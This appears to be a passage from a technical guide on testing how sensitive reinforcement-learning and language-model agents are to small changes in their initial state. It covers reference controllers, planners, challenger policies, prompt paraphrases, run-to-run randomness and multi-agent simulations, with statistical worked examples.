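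The average exponent can even hide instability in the passive system. A pole released near upright falls, and small differences in angle grow during the fall. The pole then swings below the cart, so the exponent averaged over 1,000 steps can be close to zero, although the balancing task takes place entirely in the unstable region near upright.

Comparing policies trained by different methods is more informative. In the three simplest tasks, runs converged under SAC and TD3 but separated under Dreamer V3. The environment was the same, so the difference must come from the policies. In the walker and cheetah tasks, runs separated under all three methods, which could be due to the body, the reward or a weakness the methods share.

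In Walker Stand, the penalised version of Dreamer V3 had a 61% lower exponent than the unpenalised version and earned about 1% less reward, so at least that share of the exponent wasn't needed for standing well. In Walker Walk, the exponent was only 13% lower at equal reward. The remaining 87% may still be avoidable, because the lowest exponent among the competent policies tested is only an upper limit on what the task requires.

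In a deterministic simulator, a tester can keep the body close to the states of interest by recording the actions from the original run and replaying them unchanged from the perturbed start. The tester then compares the result with an ordinary perturbed run, in which the policy reacts. Suppose a gap of 10⁻⁴ grows to 8×10⁻⁴ after 20 steps under the replayed actions. If the gap reaches only 2×10⁻⁴ when the policy reacts, the policy is correcting most of the disturbance. If it reaches 5×10⁻³, the policy is amplifying the disturbance. The comparison is useful only while the gap is small, because the recorded actions soon stop fitting the body's position.

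### A reference run from the same two starts

When an agent's return differs between two starts, the most useful control is to run another competent controller from the same two starts. The table shows the four possible results.

| Agent, original start | Agent, perturbed start | Reference, original start | Reference, perturbed start | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | 120 | 312 | 309 | The agent mishandles the perturbed start |
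| 310 | 120 | 312 | 118 | The perturbed start is harder |
| 120 | 120 | 312 | 309 | The agent is insensitive but poor |
| 310 | 305 | 312 | 118 | The reference has a weakness of its own |

In a deterministic simulator, the first result proves that the agent could have earned at least 189 more from the perturbed start, since the reference did. The second result is much weaker evidence because both controllers may share a fault, as with the validation policies described earlier.

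A planner is less likely than another trained policy to share the agent's faults. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool based on this idea. AIProbe generates 10,000 combinations of environment and task. For each one, a planner tries sequences of actions in the simulator, backing up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. If the planner finds a way to the goal and the agent doesn't, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If the planner also fails after searching for up to an hour and a half, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment.

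In Lava, where the agent must cross a grid without stepping on lava, the planner found no solution for about 6,815 of the 10,000 combinations. The agent solved all the others. If the planner was right, every failure was on an impossible task and none was the agent's fault. CureFuzz reported about 214,000 failures by the same agent in Lava, and most of those were probably on impossible tasks too.

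The ACAS Xu results are harder to interpret. The planner solved all but 25 of the combinations, and the publicly available agent failed 263 of the solvable ones. Mehta and colleagues deliberately added faults to three other versions of the agent, yet these failed only 96 to 125 each. Either the faults accidentally helped or the failure counts don't measure the agents' quality well.

AIProbe varies whole tasks rather than making small changes to one initial state, but a tester could run its planner from both an initial state and a slightly changed copy. The planner searches for any safe route to the goal and ignores the return, so this test would detect only cases where the change turns the agent's success into failure. If the actions or states are continuous, the planner can't try them all, so a failed search doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

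A planner that experiments in the simulator also has an unfair advantage, because it learns the consequences of an action before committing to it. Suppose the car's speedometer is accurate only to 0.5 m/s and shows 20 at both 20.0 and 20.1 m/s. The planner would brake at one speed and drive on at the other. A policy that relies on the speedometer can't tell the two speeds apart, so it must be wrong at one of them, however well it decides. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) makes this point about agents that act on stored information that may be out of date. Comparing them with a planner that knows the hidden truth doesn't separate bad decisions from unavoidable uncertainty, so the paper limits its reference planner to the information the agent has. If a tester compares the agent with both kinds of planner and only the fully informed one does better, better sensors may help more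 than further training.

### A challenger trained on the agent's own runs

Often no second policy exists, and a planner is too slow. Delta, the fuzzer that He and colleagues describe in *Learning from the Test*, therefore makes its own reference, called the challenger. It first spends two hours searching for failures with CureFuzz and stores every run. It then trains the challenger on those runs alone. Finally, it spends another two hours running both agents from the same starts and flags each start from which the challenger earns more reward, by any margin.

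The table gives averages over five repeats for BCQ, the training method whose challengers flagged the most starts. Hopper is a simulated robot with one leg, and Walker2D is one with two.

| Task | Agent's average return | Challenger's average return | Starts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 |
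| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 |

In a deterministic simulator, each flag proves that the agent could have earned more from that start, but not that the challenger is the better agent. In Acrobot, the challenger did slightly worse on average and still produced the most flags. Two different policies of equal quality would each beat the other from some starts, so these figures would be easier to interpret alongside the number of starts from which the original agent won.

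A flag may also be trivial. MountainCar subtracts one point per step, so reaching the hilltop one step sooner is enough for a flag. The 3,752 flagged starts there led to only three or four kinds of trajectory, which suggests that a few weaknesses were counted many times. The number of flags also depends on the challenger. In MountainCar, a challenger trained to imitate the recorded actions had an average return within one point of the BCQ challenger's, but produced only a third as many flags.

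A challenger learns only from situations the agent has been in, so it may never see a better solution. He and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a challenger's failure to win confirms that the agent is already near-optimal. They acknowledge this problem elsewhere in the paper, where they describe the number of flags as a lower limit on the agent's faults.

In simulators with randomness, the test can flag a start by chance. For a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, Delta runs each agent five times from each start and flags the start if a rank test gives a p-value below 0.05. This rule would flag about 4.8% of starts even if the two agents were equally good. Delta flagged 88 starts, as many as chance would produce in about 1,850 tests. The best of the other search methods flagged 32 with the same rule, so chance probably doesn't explain all of Delta's flags, unless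 Delta tested far more starts.

Repairing the agents provides the best evidence that some of the flags are real faults. He et al. trained each agent further on the runs in which its challenger had won. The average return rose in all five tasks, including by 12% in Walker2D. The repaired Hopper agent avoided failure from 74% of the starts that had made the original fail, but a new search with CureFuzz found only 31% fewer failures than the first search. Part of the improvement was therefore specific to situations close to the known failures.

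Delta tests each starting state separately and doesn't compare neighbouring states. To investigate a sensitive pair, the tester has to run the challenger from both starting states, as they would with any other reference.

### Four combinations of return and sensitivity

The following procedure puts the return and the sensitivity score together:

1. Run the agent from the original start and from several valid perturbed copies, and measure the noise floor.
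2. Run a reference from the same starts. Count the agent's return as high if its average comes close to the reference's, by a margin chosen in advance. If no reference exists, use the return the application needs.
3. Count the sensitivity as high if the difference in return is clearly above the noise floor and large enough to matter in use.
4. Find the combination in the table.

| Return | Sensitivity | What it suggests | Next check |
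|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent copes well with this kind and size of change | Compare the trajectories for changes of route, then try other variables and larger changes |
| High | High | The start is near a boundary in the task, or the agent has a weak spot among good starts | Compare the agent with the reference at the worst perturbed start |
| Low | High | The agent can do the task from some of these starts but not reliably | Compare a good run with a bad one, and check whether the reference succeeds where the agent fails |
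| Low | Low | The agent fails consistently, or the task is impossible from here | Run a planner or a second policy from the original start |

If the agent's return and sensitivity are both low from a given start, and every reference fails there too, the start counts as unresolved. If a reference succeeds there, the agent lacks a skill, and measuring its sensitivity more precisely won't help.

When sensitivity is high and the reference does much better from the worst start, the tester can look for the agent's mistake. The tester saves the simulator's state at every step of the agent's bad run, then starts the reference from the state halfway through. If the reference still succeeds, the decisive mistake came later, and if it fails, the mistake probably came earlier. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the last recoverable step of a 1,000-step run in about ten attempts, if the reference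 fails from every state after the mistake. The tester can then examine the agent's action at that step, although an earlier action may have already made recovery difficult.

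## Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model starts mostly from text, whereas the agents described so far start from numbers, such as joint angles or the positions of cars. The model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes a reply by adding one token after another. A program called a scaffold turns the model into an agent by running any command in the reply, such as a search through some files, then adding the result to the text and having the model continue.

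The initial state is everything in place before the model writes its first token:

- the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions
- the text of the task
- the files, databases and websites the agent can reach
- the list of tools, with a description of each
- any notes the agent has kept from earlier sessions

The policy consists of the model, the scaffold's rules and the method of choosing tokens. A developer who always uses the same system prompt may prefer to count the prompt as part of the policy. The test runs the same way, but changing the prompt then means comparing two agents instead of two initial states of the same agent.

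### Changes without an agreed size

If a tester moves the last of ten tools to the top of the list, the size of the change could be 1 because one tool was moved, 10 because all ten changed position, or 9 because nine pairs swapped order. Nothing about the agent makes one count more correct than the others. Counting characters works no better for changes in wording. "Delete the old logs" and "Remove outdated log files" have few words in common but mean the same thing, while inserting "not" into an instruction adds only four characters and reverses its meaning.

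A sentence encoder can measure differences in meaning. This network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) uses embeddings to compare an agent's successive outputs, with the similarities adjusted to match human ratings. Its conclusions depend only on which texts are closer together, so they would hold under any measure that keeps the same order. The sensitivity score also depends on how far apart the texts are, because it divides by the distance.

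Two common measures are the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and the Euclidean distance. For embeddings of length 1, the Euclidean distance is the square root of twice the cosine distance, so the two always agree on which paraphrase is further from the original. They can still disagree about which one the agent is more sensitive to:

| Paraphrase | Fall in success rate | Cosine distance | Score | Euclidean distance | Score |
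|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 0.10 | 100 | 0.45 | 22 |
| B | 15 points | 0.20 | 75 | 0.63 | 24 |

The distance between two prompts inside the agent's own model can depend on the layer where it is measured. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) put the same questions to small language models in 12 templates with the same meaning. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between two versions of a question grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. A tester who calculates sensitivity by dividing the difference in output by this distance could therefore get very different results depending on the layer. Liu and Chu also found that the template usually influenced the model's raw output more than the question did. They tested only single-token predictions, so this is weak evidence about agents that work through a long task.

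As with the taxi that can only move by whole cells, the tester can drop the division and use a list of permitted edits, such as ten paraphrases of the task and ten orderings of the tool list. Someone should also check that every paraphrase describes the same task.

### How soon identical runs separate

To tell whether a paraphrase changed an agent's outcome, a tester first needs to know how much outcomes vary when the prompt stays the same (the noise floor). For these agents, that variation is high. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured it on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent solves a problem if its code changes pass automated tests. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

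Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. With the simpler of the two scaffolds, identically configured runs of Qwen3-32B first differed at a median of token 9 at the default temperature and token 32 at temperature zero. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further on programming, the medians were 5 and 56. For each combination, the success rate over the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten runs.

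A different token doesn't always change an agent's behaviour, because "let me search" and "let me check" can lead to the same command. They led to different commands in one pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero, where the task was to add a method to a class in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. One run then continued with "Let me search" and looked inside a single file, while the other continued with "Let me check" and looked through a whole directory. The first run put its code in the wrong place and caused a syntax error, but the second solved the task.

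Bjarnason and colleagues trace the opposite outcomes to the difference in wording at token 94. That is plausible, but one pair of runs can't establish it, because randomness continued to affect both runs after that token. A tester could check by resuming the agent 20 times from each wording. If the success rates were about the same, something later in the original runs must have decided the outcome.

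#### Why temperature zero doesn't make runs repeat

The model computes a score for each token by adding up a very large number of rounded values. As with the driving simulators, adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the total. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing at the same time. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores highest, and the model then continues from a different text. An agent writes thousands of tokens, so there are many chances for a near-tie. Tools can also behave differently between runs, for instance if a command times out in one run and finishes in the other.

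Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread of success rates between runs in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. It can also make the agent worse. With the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its default temperature but only 20.4% at zero. A tester who sets the temperature to zero to make comparisons less noisy may therefore be testing a much weaker agent than the one people use.

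#### How often outcomes are mixed

Bjarnason and colleagues also report pass@k, the share of problems that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the share that it solves in all k attempts. The difference between them is the share of problems with mixed outcomes.

| Agent, at default temperature | Average attempt | At least once in 5 | All 5 times | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
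| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude from this comparison that better models are more consistent, but the scaffold also matters. Devstral-2 was the steadier of the two models in the table, yet in the R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature zero it was the least steady of all, as measured by how much five attempts raised the success rate (24.9 points).

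### Testing one paraphrase

If an agent solves a task half the time, two runs from the same prompt will have opposite outcomes with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one half. A tester who runs the original prompt once and a paraphrase once will therefore see the outcome change half the time, even if the paraphrase has no effect.

More runs help, but ten runs with each prompt can reveal only the largest effects. Suppose the agent succeeds in six of ten runs with the original prompt and three of ten with the paraphrase. Fisher's exact test assumes that the wording makes no difference, so the nine successes were equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 runs. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs out of 20, and 62,120 of them split the successes at least as unevenly as six and three. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large with probability 62,120/167,960, or about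 0.37.

The paraphrase could still be harmful, since a rough 95% interval for its effect runs from a fall of 72 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 12. If the true success rates are 60% and 30%, the tester needs about 50 runs of each version for an 80% chance of a significant result. McNemar's test doesn't apply because it requires matched pairs, and these runs aren't paired. Giving two runs the same random seed does little to match them, because once one token differs, the model uses the same random number to sample from a different probability distribution.

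Counting changed outcomes makes the effect look smaller still. If the success rates are p and q, then one run of each version gives different outcomes with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same version differ with probability 2p(1 − p) for the original and 2q(1 − q) for the paraphrase. Subtracting the average of these two noise floors leaves

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)².

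If an agent succeeds in 60% of runs from one initial state and 30% from a slightly changed one, outcomes differ in 54% of pairs with one run from each state and, on average, in 45% of pairs with both runs from the same state. The 30-point fall in success therefore raises the share of differing outcomes by only nine points.

#### Consistency and robustness

Pass^k measures only consistency, because every attempt starts from the same prompt, although Bjarnason and colleagues describe it as a measure of both consistency and robustness. An agent can have either property without the other. For example, on a benchmark of 100 tasks with two wordings each, agent A might always solve only tasks 1 to 50 in the first wording and only tasks 51 to 100 in the second, which makes it consistent but not robust to rewording. Agent B might solve every task half the time in both wordings, which makes it robust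 to rewording but not consistent.

| Agent | Success rate, either wording | Pairs that disagree, same wording | Pairs that disagree, different wordings | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An agent may give the same result every time it runs on a given wording of a task, but succeed or fail depending on the wording. Another agent's results may vary between runs of the same wording, even though rewording the task doesn't change how often it succeeds. Both can have the same overall success rate, so a tester should report disagreement between repeated runs separately from disagreement between wordings.

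The number of runs needed depends on how small an effect matters. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical spread they measured, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent. A one-point difference takes 36 runs each. The same calculation applies to one agent with two system prompts if the spread is similar. For a benchmark of 500 problems, nine runs with each prompt come to 9,000 attempts. Those attempts would test only for an average effect, in which larger gains and losses on individual problems could partly cancel out.

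### Perturbing the numbers behind the prompt

A tester can make a perturbation of measurable size by changing the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts tokens before processing them. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added a small random change of known length, between 2.5×10⁻⁴ and 5×10⁻⁴, to the embeddings of a whole prompt. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and had it always choose the most probable next token.

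In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs produced identical text at first, then separated quickly once one token differed. Before that token, the perturbation affected only the network's internal values, where the gap between the runs sometimes shrank. Picking a token works like rounding, so a slight shift in the probabilities has no effect on the text unless two tokens are nearly tied, in which case it changes a whole word.

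The gap therefore doesn't grow at a steady rate, and Jaca and colleagues found no reliable Lyapunov exponent. The method used on the walker, which repeatedly shrank the gap before it could saturate, doesn't work for text because the difference between two words can't be scaled down. Jaca and colleagues instead count the tokens before the first difference. A low count means that a perturbation soon reaches a point where the model's most likely next tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

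The precision limit described earlier still applies when the size of the perturbation is known. Within one pass through the network, the internal change was almost exactly proportional to the perturbation. But below a certain size, shrinking the perturbation further no longer reduced the internal change, because the model calculated with 16-bit numbers.

Another experiment limited how much of the preceding text the model could use while writing. When it could use only the current token, the perturbation could not spread. With very short windows the texts diverged almost at once, and with long ones they diverged later. With intermediate windows they never diverged, because the perturbed prompt left the window before it changed any token, and both runs then continued from identical text. An agent whose scaffold drops old text might lose a small perturbation in the same way, although Bjarnason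 and colleagues used only scaffolds that keep all of it.

The method leaves out most of what someone testing agents wants to know. No user can type a prompt whose embedding is off by 10⁻⁴, because any change of wording changes at least one whole token. A paraphrase therefore starts with two different texts, whereas the small-perturbation experiment only ends with them. Jaca and colleagues also compared texts and internal states rather than success at a task, and their model had no tools or files. The results for whole texts come from one small model. They are more useful for explaining why tiny rounding errors on a server can make two identical runs diverge than for predicting how an agent will react to a reworded request.

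### When agents interact

A small change can grow or fade as several agents react to one another. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

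Every player received a persona, a short description of a strategic participant who wants the highest long-term payoff. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated in 98.2% of choices when the persona was a plain paragraph and in 23.0% when it was a bulleted list. With 30 runs in each condition, chance can't explain a gap of 75 points. The format may not be the only cause, because the wording also changed slightly. The paragraph describes a participant "focused on maximizing" the payoff, while the list contains a direct instruction to maximise it.

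To measure what the interaction contributed, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four simple programs. One repeats its opponent's last move, one chooses at random, one always cooperates and one always defects. Against these programs, the change of persona shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points. The shift was 48.1 points larger when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other. Playing a copy also increased the shift for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 46.2 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (by 28.7), but reduced it by 8.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2.

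Some of this may not be amplification, because the two situations differ in more than the interaction. When two copies play each other, both get the new persona, but when the model plays a program, only the model does. Three of the four programs also ignore what the model does, so they can't pass the effect back to it. Changing the persona of only one copy would be a fairer test. Ye and colleagues list agents' names and speaking order among the details that researchers should vary, but they didn't measure the effect of either. In the games between two copies, they randomised the order of the prompts each round so that it wouldn't consistently favour one player.

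In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions posted and replied on a social network for 15 rounds. Rewriting the personas from bullets to prose hardly affected what kind of action GPT-5.2 agents took, which matched in 99.7% of cases, but whom they chose to answer or repost matched in only 55.1%. It is unclear how much of that difference is due to the rewrite, since two runs with identical personas might not match much better. The average shift is firmer evidence of an effect, as agents with prose personas addressed people of a different opinion 5.15 percentage points more often (95% interval 4.22 to 6.07).

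The instruction an agent follows can also determine whether its output settles. Tacheny repeatedly fed a model's output back to it. When the instruction was to paraphrase the text, successive versions became more alike, but when it was to negate the text, they never settled. This shows that a single run can converge. Testing whether the loop absorbs a change to the initial state would require starting it from two slightly different texts and checking whether both runs reach the same result.

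#### A slower car in a traffic jam

The clearest claim of absorption comes from simulated traffic. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) simulated 22 cars on a circular road 230 metres long. A language model chose each car's change of speed every half second, and a conventional controller prevented collisions. Stop-and-go waves formed, as they do when people drive on a similar circular road.

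Qi and Guan compared a run in which all the cars started at 8.33 m/s with one in which the first car started at 7.0 m/s. Over the last 90 seconds of the five-minute runs, the standard deviation of speed was 1.99 m/s in the first run and 1.98 m/s in the second. They conclude that the traffic absorbed the perturbation within seconds, with no measurable lasting effect.

One pair of runs can't support that claim. The average speed over the whole run was 5.75 m/s without the slower car and 5.42 m/s with it. This gap of 0.33 m/s looks large, since the averages of three runs with the slower car, each with a different random seed, varied by only about 0.05 m/s. It could come from the early part of the run, from chance or from a lasting effect. An equal spread of speeds also doesn't mean that the same cars were in the same places, because two traffic jams can have the same statistics even if every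 car in them has followed a different path.

With a language model in every car, the road always became congested. Qi and Guan found that the outcome was much less predictable when the model drove only some of the cars and the conventional controller drove the rest. With two model-driven cars, traffic flowed freely in all three runs, and with six it was congested in all ten. With five, it flowed freely in five runs and was congested in six.

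Near that tipping point, either a slower first car or chance could plausibly determine whether the road jams. A stronger test of the initial speed would use five model-driven cars and compare how often the road jams from each starting speed. If the slower start raised the share of jams from 55% to 75%, the tester would need about 90 runs at each speed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
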